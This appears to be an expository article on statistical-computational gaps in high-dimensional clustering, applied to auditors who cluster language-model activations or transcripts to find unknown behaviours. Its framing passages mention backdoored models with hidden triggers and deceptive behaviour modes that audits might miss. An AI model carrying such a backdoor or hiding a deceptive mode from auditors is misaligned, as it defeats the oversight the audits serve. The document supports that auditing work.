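# The statistical-computational gap in clustering and the discovery of behaviour modes in neural network activations

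## What it would mean for clustering to miss a real behaviour

Clustering means sorting data points into groups without labels that show where each point belongs. A statistical-computational gap is a range of conditions in which the data hold enough information to do this, but no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable amount of time. Statisticians, computer scientists and physicists have worked out where such gaps lie for simple mathematical models of clustered data. These gaps matter for auditing AI systems because some auditors look for unknown behaviours by clustering a neural network's internal states or outputs. If their data fall in a gap, they could miss a behaviour even though the data contain enough information to find it.

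### What auditors cluster, and why without labels

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. In Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model used in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the vector has 2,560 entries, so each token's activation at a given layer is a point in 2,560-dimensional space. Auditors also work with transcripts, the written records of what a model read and wrote. A separate model can turn each transcript into a vector, which makes it a point in a space too.

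A behaviour mode is a group of inputs or outputs on which a model acts in one distinct way, such as refusing a request or deceiving the user. Researchers who use clustering hope that the inputs in one mode produce activation vectors scattered around a common centre, some distance from the centre of all the other vectors.

An auditor who already suspects deception can collect labelled examples of it and train a classifier, which is usually easier than clustering. But auditors often have no such suspicion. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with deliberately implanted behaviours, rates a tool's output by whether it would help someone who has no idea what the implanted behaviour is. An auditor could try prompts until something odd happens, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes that search as resource-intensive.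 Clustering doesn't require the auditor to guess the behaviour first. *When Agents Talk* (2026) used it to sort 4,943 posts by AI agents on the social network Moltbook by meaning, without preset categories. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) groups a model's sampled outputs by their content and the internal computation behind them, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one output to study. Activations can be clustered in the same way, and *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes sorting a million of them and only then giving the groups names such as "verbs" or "place names".

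Clustering can miss a behaviour because the behaviour never occurs in the data. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which screens transcripts for anomalies, gives the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. If no transcript contains the trigger, no analysis of those transcripts will reveal the backdoor. The remedy is to collect better data. A statistical-computational gap is a different problem, because it concerns behaviours that occur in the data often enough to be recoverable in principle.

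### Two clouds that overlap

Most of the theory concerns the isotropic Gaussian mixture, in which n data points in d dimensions fall into K groups, each with its own centre. Each point equals its group's centre plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² in every coordinate ("isotropic" means that the noise is equally strong in all directions). The analyst sees only the points. For an auditor, n is the number of activations or transcripts, d is the length of each vector, and K counts the behaviour modes along with any other groups in the data, such as topics or languages. The ratio α = n/d is the number of data points per dimension.

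How far apart the groups lie is the separation. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, define it for two centres μ₁ and μ₂ as

Δ² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²),

and with more than two groups they take the closest pair of centres. Dividing by the noise variance makes Δ² a pure number: multiplying all the data by ten leaves it unchanged.

In one dimension, two bell curves of equal size whose centres lie one σ apart add up to a single hump, so a histogram gives no hint of two groups. When the number of dimensions d is large, each coordinate of the noise adds about σ² to its squared length, so the noise vector has length about σ√d, and this length hardly varies from point to point. The points of a group therefore occupy a thin shell around their centre, with almost none near the centre. Kakade calculates in the lecture notes *Clustering; Single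 Linkage; and Pairwise Distance Concentration* that the number of points needed before even one falls within half the shell's radius grows exponentially with d. Looking for a dense spot and calling it a centre, which works well in two or three dimensions, fails here.

If d = 2,560, σ = 1 and two centres are 4 apart, then Δ² = 8. Every point lies about 51 from its own centre, give or take 0.7, so the two shells of points almost coincide. Overlap is common in real data. *A Two-round Variant of EM for Gaussian Mixtures* (2013) reports fitting one Gaussian to each of the ten digits in a set of handwritten numerals and finding a distance between centres as small as 0.63 of a cloud's radius. In the example here, that ratio is only about 0.08, so the overlap is much worse.

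The University of Edinburgh's *High-Dimensional Spaces (3)* (2019), another set of lecture notes, shows that the squared distance between two points is about 2d if they come from the same group, and about 2d plus the squared distance between the groups' centres if they don't. In the example, these squared distances are about 5,120 and 5,136. But the squared distance of any single pair fluctuates by about 143, much more than the difference of 16, so pairs within a group and pairs across groups look about equally far apart.

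The groups still differ clearly on average. Someone who knew the two centres could project all the points onto the line through them. Along that line the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the centres are 4 apart, so a cut at the midpoint would misplace about 2% of the points. More generally, Kakade notes that the distance between centres needed for correct sorting does not grow with d if the centres are known, whereas a method that compares pairs of points needs a distance that grows like d^(1/4). Even without the centres, averaging over about 80 unconnected pairs within groups, and as many across groups, shrinks the fluctuation in each average to about the size of the difference between them, but choosing those pairs requires already knowing the groups.

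Real activations will not follow this mixture model exactly. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* that most work on such gaps assumes independent, homogeneous observations without outliers, and that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. The model is still useful because researchers can calculate its limits.

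### The basic algorithms

The goal of k-means is to divide the points into K groups so that the sum of squared distances between each point and its group's average is as small as possible. Checking every division takes too long, so people use Lloyd's algorithm. It starts with K guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The algorithm is fast, but it can produce a bad grouping if the starting centres are poorly chosen.

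Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. To cluster with it, an analyst keeps the K leading directions, describes each point by K numbers instead of d, and groups the points using those K numbers. This works when the differences between groups add enough variance for the leading directions to reflect the groups rather than the noise.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until K remain. In the single-linkage version, the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members.

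Single linkage fails in the example above because it depends on individual pairs of points. According to Even and colleagues, it needs a separation of order √(d log n), which is roughly 150 for 10,000 points, and the example has a separation of only 8. PCA pools all the points, and by the formula of Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, it begins to detect the two groups at about 160 points. An auditor who ran only single linkage would miss a group that a standard tool finds in seconds. The auditor would have chosen the wrong method, and the failure should not count as evidence of a statistical-computational gap.

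### Better than chance, and the hard region

The names of the groups are arbitrary, so to score a clustering one first matches its groups to the true ones in the most favourable way. Lesieur and colleagues then take the fraction of points in the right group and rescale it:

overlap = (fraction correct − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

Random guessing gives an overlap of 0 and a perfect sorting gives 1. With 20 equal groups, placing 24% of the points correctly gives an overlap of 0.2. Recovery better than chance means the overlap stays above zero as n and d grow large together. An auditor would normally want much more than this, but a method that fails even this test has recovered nothing about which points belong to which group.

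The information threshold is the separation above which some procedure meets the success criterion, however long it takes to run. Below this threshold, no procedure can meet it, because the points do not contain enough information. The computational threshold is the separation above which a known polynomial-time algorithm meets the criterion. If the computational threshold is higher than the information threshold, the separations between them form the hard region.

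In the analysis of Lesieur and colleagues, a mixture has a hard region only when K exceeds a number that grows with α, and a mixture of two equal groups has none. They describe the hard region through approximate message passing, an algorithm that passes estimates back and forth between the points and the centres. In this region, the algorithm stays at an uninformative estimate if it starts without any knowledge of the groups, but stays close to the true grouping if it starts there. The estimate near the true grouping fits the data better than the uninformative one, but nobody knows a fast way to reach it. A new algorithm could lower the computational threshold, which is defined by the best known algorithms, but not the information threshold, which the model fixes.

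An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Comparing all pairs among a million points takes about 5 × 10¹¹ distance calculations, which is feasible. Trying every division of just 100 points into two groups means checking more than 10²⁹ cases. But polynomial-time algorithms are not always practical. Maleki and colleagues give the example of the sum-of-squares method, a powerful polynomial-time technique that, by one estimate, needs about a petabyte of memory for a modest problem with 100 variables. Exhaustive search can also be practical when the input is small, since a laptop can try all of the roughly half a million ways to divide 20 points into two groups. The auditor's practical limit may therefore be somewhat above or below the theoretical one.

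### Why the NP-hardness of k-means does not settle the matter

For an isotropic mixture, the exact k-means solution is also the most likely grouping given the data, and Even and colleagues proved that it reaches the information threshold up to a constant factor. But Aloise, Deshpande and colleagues (2009) proved in *NP-Hardness of Euclidean Sum-of-Squares Clustering* that the k-means problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently (Roughgarden, 2020, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*), and hardly anyone believes that such an algorithm exists.

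NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, so it does not prove that the hard region is real. An algorithm for an NP-hard problem can still be fast and correct on almost every input that arises in practice. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) similarly note in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* that clustering a random mixture is an average-case problem, and worst-case results give little information about it. Besides, the auditor wants the groups, not necessarily the k-means minimum. Even and colleagues report that with two groups and isotropic noise, a simple version of Lloyd's algorithm sorts every point correctly whenever any method can, whatever the dimension.

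*Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter* (Daniely, Linial and Saks, 2012) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that people only care about data that can be clustered well, and that in many such cases a good clustering can be found efficiently. Lloyd's algorithm regularly returns sensible groups in practice, which supports this view, but the evidence is biased because people see the clusters their algorithms find and rarely learn of the ones they missed. *Clustering is Easy When ... What?* (Ben-David, 2015) examines how much separation the theorems behind this view require. One of them needs the closest centres to be at least 200 times as far apart as the average point is from its own centre. In the two-cloud example the ratio is 4 to 51, so a theorem of that kind doesn't guarantee that weak groups will be found.

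The useful question is therefore whether, for fixed n, d, K and Δ², any fast algorithm beats chance on typical data, meaning on nearly every data set drawn at random from the mixture. An auditor needs to know whether a behaviour mode in the activations or transcripts actually collected can be separated enough for some procedure to recover it, but too little for any practical algorithm to do so. If so, a clustering run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, and a somewhat faster computer would not make that evidence much stronger. More data might, because both thresholds in the mixture model fall as α rises.

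## The exact thresholds when data points and dimensions grow together

Lesieur and colleagues calculated where the two thresholds lie. In their Gaussian mixture, n and d go to infinity together while α and the number of groups, K, stay fixed, so the formulas suit data sets with roughly as many points as dimensions. The groups have equal expected size. Each coordinate of each centre is drawn independently from a Gaussian, scaled so that any two centres have separation Δ². One value of Δ² describes every pair because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so all the centres are nearly the same distance apart.

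The analyst in this model knows K, Δ² and the noise level, but not the centres or the labels. An auditor would rarely know any of the first three. This assumption may make little difference, since *Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) cites work showing that, in certain settings, an analyst who estimates such quantities from the data does equally well in the limit.

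### A low-rank matrix plus noise

Set the noise variance to 1 and write the data as a matrix X with one column per point. Then

X = √(Δ²/d) · V Sᵀ + U.

V is a d × K matrix whose columns are the centres before scaling. S has a row for each point, with a 1 in the column for the point's group and 0s elsewhere. U is noise. The product V Sᵀ has n columns but only K distinct ones, so its rank is at most K. Clustering therefore amounts to finding a low-rank matrix hidden in noise, a problem that physicists and statisticians had already studied.

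PCA estimates this kind of hidden matrix, but it doesn't use the fact that each row of S contains a single 1. Lesieur and colleagues note that using a spectral method such as PCA is equivalent to treating the labels as Gaussian numbers instead of discrete choices. An algorithm that uses the fact that the labels are discrete has more information and might succeed where PCA fails.

### Approximate message passing

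Approximate message passing, or AMP, is such an algorithm. For every point it keeps a soft label, which is a list of K probabilities, one for each group. It also keeps an estimate of every centre. Each round has these steps:

1. Estimate the centres from the soft labels. AMP adds up the points, weighting each by its probability of belonging to the group, and shrinks the result towards zero to allow for the noise that remains after averaging.
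2. Estimate the soft labels from the centres. AMP scores each point against each centre (their inner product, minus half the centre's squared length). It then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum to get probabilities.
3. In both of these steps, subtract the part of the result that comes from the algorithm's own previous estimate.

Without the third step, the algorithm would be much like Lloyd's, but with probabilities instead of firm assignments. The subtraction matters because each point contributes to its own group's average. Suppose α = 1 and K = 50, and a point is currently in a group of n/50 points. The point has weight 50/n in the group's average and squared length about d, so it adds about 50d/n = 50 to its own inner product with that average. Its inner product with its true centre is only about Δ². Unless Δ² is well above 50, the point will seem to belong to its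 current group, whether or not that group is correct.

Montanari and Venkataramanan (2017), in *Estimation of Low-Rank Matrices via Approximate Message Passing*, describe the same problem in terms of matrices. Multiplying repeatedly by the same noisy matrix makes the estimates correlated with its noise. The subtraction removes this correlation, and each new estimate then behaves like a multiple of the truth plus independent Gaussian noise. Belief propagation, a close relative of AMP, has a similar rule. Bandeira, Perry and Wein (2018) explain in *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps* that a message should not travel straight back to its source, where it would be counted as new evidence.

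### State evolution

Because the errors are Gaussian, a single number is enough to track the whole algorithm. Let b be the average probability that the soft labels give to the correct group, rescaled in the same way as the overlap, so that b = 0 is chance and b = 1 is certainty. One round of AMP changes b as follows:

q = αΔ²b / (K + αΔ²b)

new b = M(Δ²q).

Here q is the accuracy of the estimated centres, again between 0 and 1. It rises with α because each centre is then an average over more points. The function M(s), with s = Δ²q, describes how well one point can be labelled from centres of that accuracy. The point's score for the correct group is Gaussian with mean s and variance s, and its scores for the K − 1 wrong groups have mean 0 and the same variance. M(s) is the average probability assigned to the correct group based on these scores, rescaled in the same way as b.

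Earlier theorems guarantee that this recursion, called state evolution, describes AMP exactly in the limit of large n and d. We can therefore study how AMP behaves on millions of numbers by plotting the new b against the old b and seeing where the curve crosses the diagonal.

### Deriving the thresholds

If b = 0 then the new b is also 0, so an algorithm that knows nothing about the groups can stay that way. What matters is whether a tiny positive b grows or shrinks. For small s, M(s) is approximately s/K + (K − 4)s²/(2K²). Substituting the formula for q and keeping terms up to b² gives

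new b ≈ (αΔ⁴/K²) b + (α²Δ⁸/2K⁴) (K − 4 − 2K/Δ²) b²,

where Δ⁴ and Δ⁸ are the second and fourth powers of Δ².

For very small b only the first term counts. It multiplies b by αΔ⁴/K², which is greater than 1 exactly when

Δ² > K/√α.

Above this value the slight overlap that any random start has by luck grows from round to round. Below it, the overlap dies away.

PCA has the same threshold. Along the directions that separate the centres, the true variance of the data is 1 + Δ²/K, compared with 1 in all other directions. But when n is comparable to d, the sample variance of pure noise varies a lot between directions, and its largest value is about (1 + 1/√α)², which is 4 when α = 1. For α = 1, K = 50 and Δ² = 40, the groups raise the true variance only from 1 to 1.8, and the leading principal component is only noise. The leading components begin to carry information at Δ² = K/√α, the spectral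 threshold. AMP also uses the fact that labels are discrete, but discreteness has no effect on the first term of the expansion, so it helps only once b is no longer tiny.

The second term determines what happens around the threshold. At Δ² = K/√α the expression in brackets equals K − 4 − 2√α, so its sign changes at

K = 4 + 2√α.

With fewer groups than this, the curve bends downwards. Just above the spectral threshold, it rises from zero slightly above the diagonal and soon crosses it, so the accuracy grows smoothly from zero as Δ² increases. With more groups, the curve bends upwards and can start below the diagonal, cross it, and stay above it until b is large. An informative resting point therefore exists before the uninformative one becomes unstable, and AMP's accuracy jumps when Δ² passes the threshold.

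One part of the bracket reflects competition between groups. When there are many groups, a small increase in the correct group's score barely helps, because that score must still beat K − 1 others. Further increases help more. The other part, 2√α, comes from the centres. Since q cannot exceed 1, better labels improve q by less and less. The curve bends upwards if the first effect is stronger than the second.

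With K = 50, α = 1 and Δ² = 40 again, the first term multiplies b by 0.64. A start at b = 0.01 falls to about 0.007, then 0.005, and continues towards zero. From b = 0.05, however, the second term is large enough to make b grow, and the recursion ends above 0.9. These starts differ little in practical terms, since b = 0.05 means that the soft labels give the correct group a probability of about 7% on average, compared with 2% by chance. AMP would recover most of the labels if it were given that much information at the start, but otherwise it recovers none of them.

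Lesieur and colleagues find no gap when the number of groups, K, is below 4 + 2√α. In that case, AMP reaches the best possible accuracy at every separation, and no method beats chance when the separation is below K/√α. With α = 1, a hard region needs at least seven groups. But K counts topics as well as behaviours, so a single rare behaviour among many topics is not a two-group problem.

### Why a start near the truth succeeds

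Physicists explain the jump with the free energy, which is calculated for each level of accuracy from how well the groupings at that level fit the data and how many of them there are. A lower free energy means that the groupings at that level have more total probability given the data. Bandeira and colleagues stress that a large set of groupings can have the highest total probability even if none of its members fits best, because their probabilities add up.

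The resting points of state evolution are the flat points of the free energy, and the stable ones are its minima. In the hard region, the free energy has two minima. One is at b = 0, where an enormous number of groupings are unrelated to the truth and each has a mediocre fit. The other is near the truth, where far fewer groupings exist but they fit much better. A barrier separates the two minima because the groupings in between are much rarer than the unrelated ones and don't yet fit well enough to make up for it.

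AMP moves downhill from wherever it starts. A random start has almost no overlap with the truth, so it ends in the minimum at zero. A start at the true labels lies on the other side of the barrier and ends in the informative minimum. The best possible estimator, which weighs all groupings by their probability, corresponds to whichever minimum is lower. For K above 4 + 2√α, this gives four ranges as Δ² increases:

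- At first the only minimum is at zero, and even a start at the true labels drifts away from them.
- Then the informative minimum appears, but it is higher than the one at zero. For very large K this happens at Δ² ≈ √(2K log K/α), with natural logarithms here and below.
- Next the informative minimum becomes the lower one. This is the information threshold, and for large K it lies at about 2√(K log K/α). The hard region begins here.
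- Finally, at K/√α, the minimum at zero disappears and a random start succeeds too.

In the second range, an algorithm started at the true labels stays close to them. Lesieur and colleagues point out that this solution is one of exponentially many with similar likelihood, so no procedure could pick it out without already knowing the labels. Testing a clustering method by starting it at known labels can therefore show that the true grouping is stable, but not that the data are enough to identify it.

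*Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (Reeves and Pfister, 2019) describes the same kind of jump in linear regression, where the best achievable error changes abruptly when the lowest minimum moves from one place to another.

### Simulations

Lesieur and colleagues tested the predictions in simulations with α = 2. For two groups, they used 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions. AMP and PCA both began to beat chance at the predicted Δ² of 1.41 and were almost equally accurate. For 20 groups, the predicted threshold is 14.1, and they used 20,000 points in 10,000 dimensions. Just above that threshold, AMP was considerably more accurate than PCA.

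Below 14.1, AMP should have found nothing, yet some runs recovered a fraction of the 20 groups. The effect became weaker as the data sets grew. State evolution suggests that this happens because a random start has some overlap with the truth by chance, and in a finite data set that overlap can occasionally be enough for the algorithm to get past a low barrier. The edge of the hard region is therefore blurred at realistic sizes, and AMP can sometimes partly succeed where it is predicted to fail.

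Montanari and Wu ran ordinary software on much smaller data sets, with 100 points in 2,000 dimensions, using Lloyd's algorithm, hierarchical clustering, a standard routine for fitting Gaussian mixtures and a convex method that needs more computation. With several of these methods, accuracy began to rise above chance around the information threshold. This supports using the formulas at moderate sizes, but it provides little evidence about the gap, because for small K the two thresholds are too close for such a test to distinguish them.

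### What is proved

The 2016 derivation was a physics calculation that assumed the free energy formula gives the true performance of the best estimator, which nobody had proved for this kind of matrix at the time. The spectral threshold was better established because it follows from theorems about random matrices.

Banks, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, proved bounds on the information threshold without using the free energy. They measure the separation by a number ρ, which is smaller than Δ² by the factor (K − 1)/K. In their units the spectral threshold is (K − 1)/√α, and they proved that recovery better than chance is possible, given unlimited time, whenever

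ρ > 2√(K log K/α) + 2 log K.

The method is to try every grouping and score each one by multiplying the size of every group by the squared length of its average, then adding the results. The true grouping scores about Kd + nΔ². If the data were pure noise, a typical grouping would score about Kd, but the highest score among the roughly Kⁿ groupings would be larger. Standard bounds on Gaussian noise show that it would exceed Kd by at most about 2√(Kd · n log K) + 2n log K. Dividing this excess by n gives the formula above. Once nΔ² is larger than the excess, the true grouping scores higher than any grouping would in pure noise, and a similar argument shows that the best-scoring grouping must resemble the true one.

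To show when recovering the groups is impossible, Banks and colleagues compared the probability of the data under the mixture with its probability under pure noise. If the ratio of the two has a bounded mean square under pure noise, no test can reliably tell the two cases apart, and they showed that in this model no procedure can recover the groups either. For three or more groups, the mean square is bounded when ρ is below √(2(K − 1) log(K − 1)/α). For two groups, their lower bound equals the spectral threshold, which proves that two equal groups have no statistical-computational gap.

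For large K the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √2. Banks and colleagues only conjectured that the constant is 2, although Lesieur and colleagues cited their work as a proof of the large-K formula. The upper bound is also loose when K is small. With α = 1 it falls below the spectral threshold only when there are at least 26 groups, whereas the physics calculation predicts a gap from seven groups. Wu and Xu (2018) explain in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* that arguments of this type lose precision because they count each grouping as a separate chance for noise to produce a high score, although similar groupings have similar scores.

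Miolane (2017), in *Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation*, closed most of this gap in the proofs by showing that the free energy formula is correct for any fixed K and α. This justifies the information threshold that Lesieur and colleagues had derived. Montanari and Wu later calculated exact thresholds for the case in which d grows faster than n, so that α goes to zero. The spectral threshold in Δ², multiplied by √α, is K. On the same scale, the information threshold is also K up to K = 4, then 4.95 for five groups and 7.36 for eight. The two thresholds therefore separate above four groups, which agrees with the critical number 4 + 2√α as α goes to zero. They are still close at eight groups, where they differ by 8% in Δ² and 4% in distance. The large-K formula would give 8.2 for eight groups instead of 7.36, so it is a rough guide when K is small.

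With so few points per dimension, an analyst can sometimes recover the labels without learning anything useful about the centres. In the recursion, q near the threshold goes to zero as α shrinks, but Δ² grows fast enough to keep Δ²q, on which the labels depend, from vanishing. Montanari and Wu found signs of this in human genetic data. For each of ten pairs of populations, they ran k-means on 30 people from each population, with 100,000 genetic variants per person and some added noise. K-means sorted the people better than chance, but for five of the pairs, the centres estimated from two separate samples showed no significant correlation with each other. Similarly, an auditor might sort transcripts into real groups without finding a reliable direction in activation space that corresponds to them.

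The proofs leave open whether some other fast algorithm succeeds between the two thresholds. Montanari and Venkataramanan proved that AMP, started from the leading principal components, reaches the best possible accuracy in certain regimes, and noted that no known polynomial-time algorithm beats it in the others. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes AMP as the best known fast method in several settings. Exceptions include finding a hidden direction in a noisy array with three or more indices, where AMP needed an extension to match the best algorithms. Lower bounds for wider classes of algorithms, like those in *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025), are a separate kind of evidence.

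### Fifty groups with one point per dimension

For K = 50 and α = 1, the large-K formula gives an information threshold of Δ² = 2√(50 log 50), or about 28. The spectral threshold is Δ² = 50, so the hard region runs from roughly 28 to 50. The estimate of 28 may be somewhat off, but the bounds of Banks and colleagues, converted to Δ², place the information threshold between about 20 and 36.5, which is certainly below the spectral threshold.

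The region is narrow when measured by distance. Two centres with Δ² = 28 are about 7.5 noise standard deviations apart, and two with Δ² = 50 are 10 apart, which is only about 1.3 times as far. PCA starts to find the groups just above this range, while just below it no method can find them, however much computation it uses.

More data can move a problem out of the hard region. At Δ² = 28, PCA begins to work once √α reaches 50/28, or α ≈ 3.2. An auditor who has 2,560 vectors of length 2,560 would therefore need about 8,200 vectors. If α exceeds 529, the critical number of groups, 4 + 2√α, exceeds 50 and the hard region disappears.

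## Evidence that no fast algorithm does better

PCA and AMP fail between the information threshold and K/√α, but another fast algorithm might succeed there. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, nobody has the mathematical tools to rule this out for every possible algorithm. Researchers instead pick a large family of algorithms and prove that they all fail. For clustering, most of the recent results concern low-degree polynomials.

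### Polynomials in place of algorithms

The data consist of nd numbers. A polynomial in the data is a sum of products of these numbers, each product multiplied by a fixed weight. Its degree is the largest number of factors in any of the products. For example, the inner product of two points has degree 2.

A polynomial outputs a number rather than a list of cluster labels, so Even and colleagues study how well a polynomial can predict x, which is 1 if points 1 and 2 belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. With K equal groups, x is 1 with probability 1/K. The best prediction that ignores the data is always 1/K, which gives a mean squared error of 1/K − 1/K², or 0.0196 for 50 groups. An accurate clustering gives better predictions. If it misplaces a fraction f of the points, the predictions of x that follow from it have a mean squared error of at most 2f, so misplacing 0.5% of the points gives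 at most 0.01. If no polynomial of degree about log n does noticeably better than the constant prediction 1/K, researchers take this as evidence that clustering is computationally hard.

One reason for this reading is that polynomials of this kind can approximate many standard algorithms. PCA software typically multiplies a starting vector by the same matrix repeatedly, and about log n multiplications are enough to reveal a direction that stands out from the noise. Each multiplication raises the degree by a fixed amount. Low-degree polynomials can also approximate AMP.

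The other reason is the method's track record. A standard test case is the planted clique, a group of k nodes that are all linked to one another, hidden in a random network of n nodes where every other pair is linked with probability 1/2. Exhaustive search can find the clique once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, but every known fast algorithm needs k of order √n. For a million nodes, these numbers are about 40 and 1,000. Low-degree polynomials also fail when k is well below √n, so they do as well as the best algorithms found in decades of research. Even and colleagues list community detection and several versions of PCA as further problems where low-degree polynomials match the best known algorithms.

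### Chains of points

A short calculation shows where low-degree polynomials should stop working for clustering. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the centres are random, as in the model of Lesieur and colleagues. The inner product of two points averages about Δ² if they share a group and about 0 if they don't, with fluctuations of about √d in both cases. Comparing two points directly therefore works only if Δ² is well above √d.

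A polynomial can also compare them through a third point i. It multiplies the inner product of 1 and i by the inner product of i and 2, and adds up the results for all i. If points 1 and 2 share a group, about n/K of the intermediate points belong to it as well, and each of these contributes Δ⁴ on average. The noise comes from all n intermediate points and adds up to about √n · d. Relative to the direct comparison, the signal has grown by a factor of nΔ²/K and the noise by √(nd), so the ratio of signal to noise has changed by a factor of

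Δ²√α / K.

Each further point in the chain multiplies the ratio by the same factor. If Δ² is above K/√α, the factor is greater than 1, and a chain of about log n points can make a very weak signal reliable. If Δ² is below K/√α, each added point lowers the ratio, so the direct comparison is best. Chains should therefore fail when Δ² is below both √d and K/√α. K/√α is also the spectral threshold, as expected, because repeated multiplication in PCA amounts to adding up such chains.

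Polynomials can combine points in much more complicated patterns than chains, and the difficult part is to prove that none of these patterns helps. Even and colleagues did this in 2024 for d ≥ n. They proved that polynomials of degree about log n fail when Δ² is smaller, by some power of log n, than

min(√d, √(dK²/n)),

where √(dK²/n) is K/√α written out. A year later, *Computational lower bounds in latent models*, by the same three researchers, extended the result to dimensions far below n. It also removed the logarithmic factor from the spectral term, so that for K well below √n polynomials provably fail right up to K/√α. At half of that threshold, with 50 groups, no such polynomial can bring the error in predicting x below 0.0188, compared with 0.0196 for the constant answer.

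The proof first rules out most products of data entries because they carry no information about x. A product can be useful only if it links points 1 and 2 through a connected pattern of points and coordinates in which each point contributes at least two entries. Each additional point also multiplies the contribution by about 1/K, the chance that the point belongs to the right group. Summing the contributions of the remaining patterns gives the bound. The 2024 proof worked only for d ≥ n because it bounded less tightly how the contributions shrink with each point. The later proof uses a much simpler method, which fixes the group labels first and then calculates the remaining dependence.

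These results concern very large data sets. The 2025 theorem has explicit constants, and with realistic numbers it proves almost nothing. For d = 2,560 it covers polynomials of degree 4 at most, and at degree 4 only separations below 0.0002. With 50 groups and degree log n, n would have to exceed 10³⁸ before the theorem reached the spectral threshold. This is because the proof contains a factor of D¹⁸, where D is the degree, and the true requirement is probably much milder. But for data sets of ordinary size, the best evidence about where fast methods stop working is the simulations by Lesieur and colleagues, which tested only AMP and PCA.

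The term √d matters when K is larger than about √n. Lesieur and colleagues kept K fixed while n grew, so their analysis did not cover this case, and their threshold is too high there. With 200 groups and n = d = 2,560, the spectral threshold is 200, but single linkage needs only about √(d log n), or roughly 140.

On the information side, Even and colleagues proved that the threshold is of order

√(dK log K/n) + log K.

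This agrees, up to a constant factor, with the bounds that Banks and colleagues derived for random centres, but it holds for any centres with the given minimum separation. Above the threshold, the fraction of points that exact k-means misplaces falls exponentially in the smaller of Δ² and nΔ⁴/(dK).

Comparing the two formulas shows that there is a gap only if the number of dimensions exceeds n(log K)²/K², or equivalently if α is below (K/log K)². For 50 groups, α must be below about 160. The exact calculation gave a limit of 529, and the two can differ this much because the formulas here leave out constant factors. K must also be somewhat smaller than n, because if there are nearly as many groups as points, each group has only a few members to average over, and even an exhaustive search gains little over comparing pairs.

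Known algorithms reach the polynomial bound, up to logarithmic factors, whenever n ≤ dK. If K is above √n, single linkage is enough. Otherwise, hierarchical clustering works after projecting the points onto the K leading principal components. The projection keeps a fixed share of the signal once Δ² exceeds K/√α. The projected points have only K coordinates, so comparing pairs requires a separation of about √K instead of √d. When n ≤ dK, √K is no larger than K/√α, so the clustering step adds no requirement beyond logarithmic factors.

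### When points are plentiful

Once n exceeds dK, the projection is easy and comparing pairs becomes the bottleneck. Comparing pairs still needs a separation of about √K however many points the analyst collects, whereas the information threshold drops to about log K. For 50 groups, the two thresholds are roughly 7 and 4, close enough that constants and logarithmic factors could account for the whole difference. For 10,000 groups, they are roughly 100 and 9.

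Liu and Li showed in 2022 that a polynomial-time algorithm can nearly reach the statistical limit on separation if n is large enough. Their method uses moment tensors. The moment tensor of order q is the table of averages, over all data points, of products of q coordinates. PCA uses only the table of order 2. According to Carpentier and Verzelen, the method recovers the groups when Δ² exceeds (log K)^(1+ε) by a constant factor, for any ε > 0. It needs at least (dK)^(C/ε) points, where C is a large constant that Liu and Li did not work out. With d = 2,560 and K = 50, even an exponent of 3 would mean 2 × 10¹⁵ points. The remaining question is how many points a fast method needs.

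Higher-order moments are necessary because second moments can fail to reveal the groups. Suppose there are 2d centres, one at distance Δ from the origin in each direction along each coordinate axis. In three dimensions, these are the centres of the six faces of a cube. Every coordinate then has variance 1 + Δ²/d, and different coordinates are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix is therefore a multiple of the identity, as it would be for a single round cloud of points. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot single one out, even with unlimited data.

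The fourth moments do reveal the centres. For example, when d = 3 and Δ = 6, a third of the centres' weight along an axis lies at ±6 and the rest at 0, so the fourth power averages 432. Along the diagonal through a corner of the die, all the weight lies at about ±3.5, and the average is 144. Noise adds the same amount to both. An algorithm that searches for directions with a large fourth moment would find the axes.

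This kind of balance requires more than d centres. Measured from their common average, d or fewer centres span fewer than d directions, and PCA can find the directions they do span. But it may then be blind inside that smaller space. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension*, used this idea to prove a stronger bound for d ≥ K. They placed the centres in opposite pairs on randomly oriented perpendicular axes, and showed that low-degree polynomials fail when Δ² is below

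min(K/n^(1/4), √K),

up to logarithmic factors. Once n is larger than both d² and K², this is a higher barrier than the spectral threshold.

An extension of the chain calculation, which the same two researchers give in their November 2026 paper on random centres, explains the exponent. If each intermediate point in a pattern has q links instead of two, it changes the square of the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of

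nΔ^(2q) / (K²d^(q/2)).

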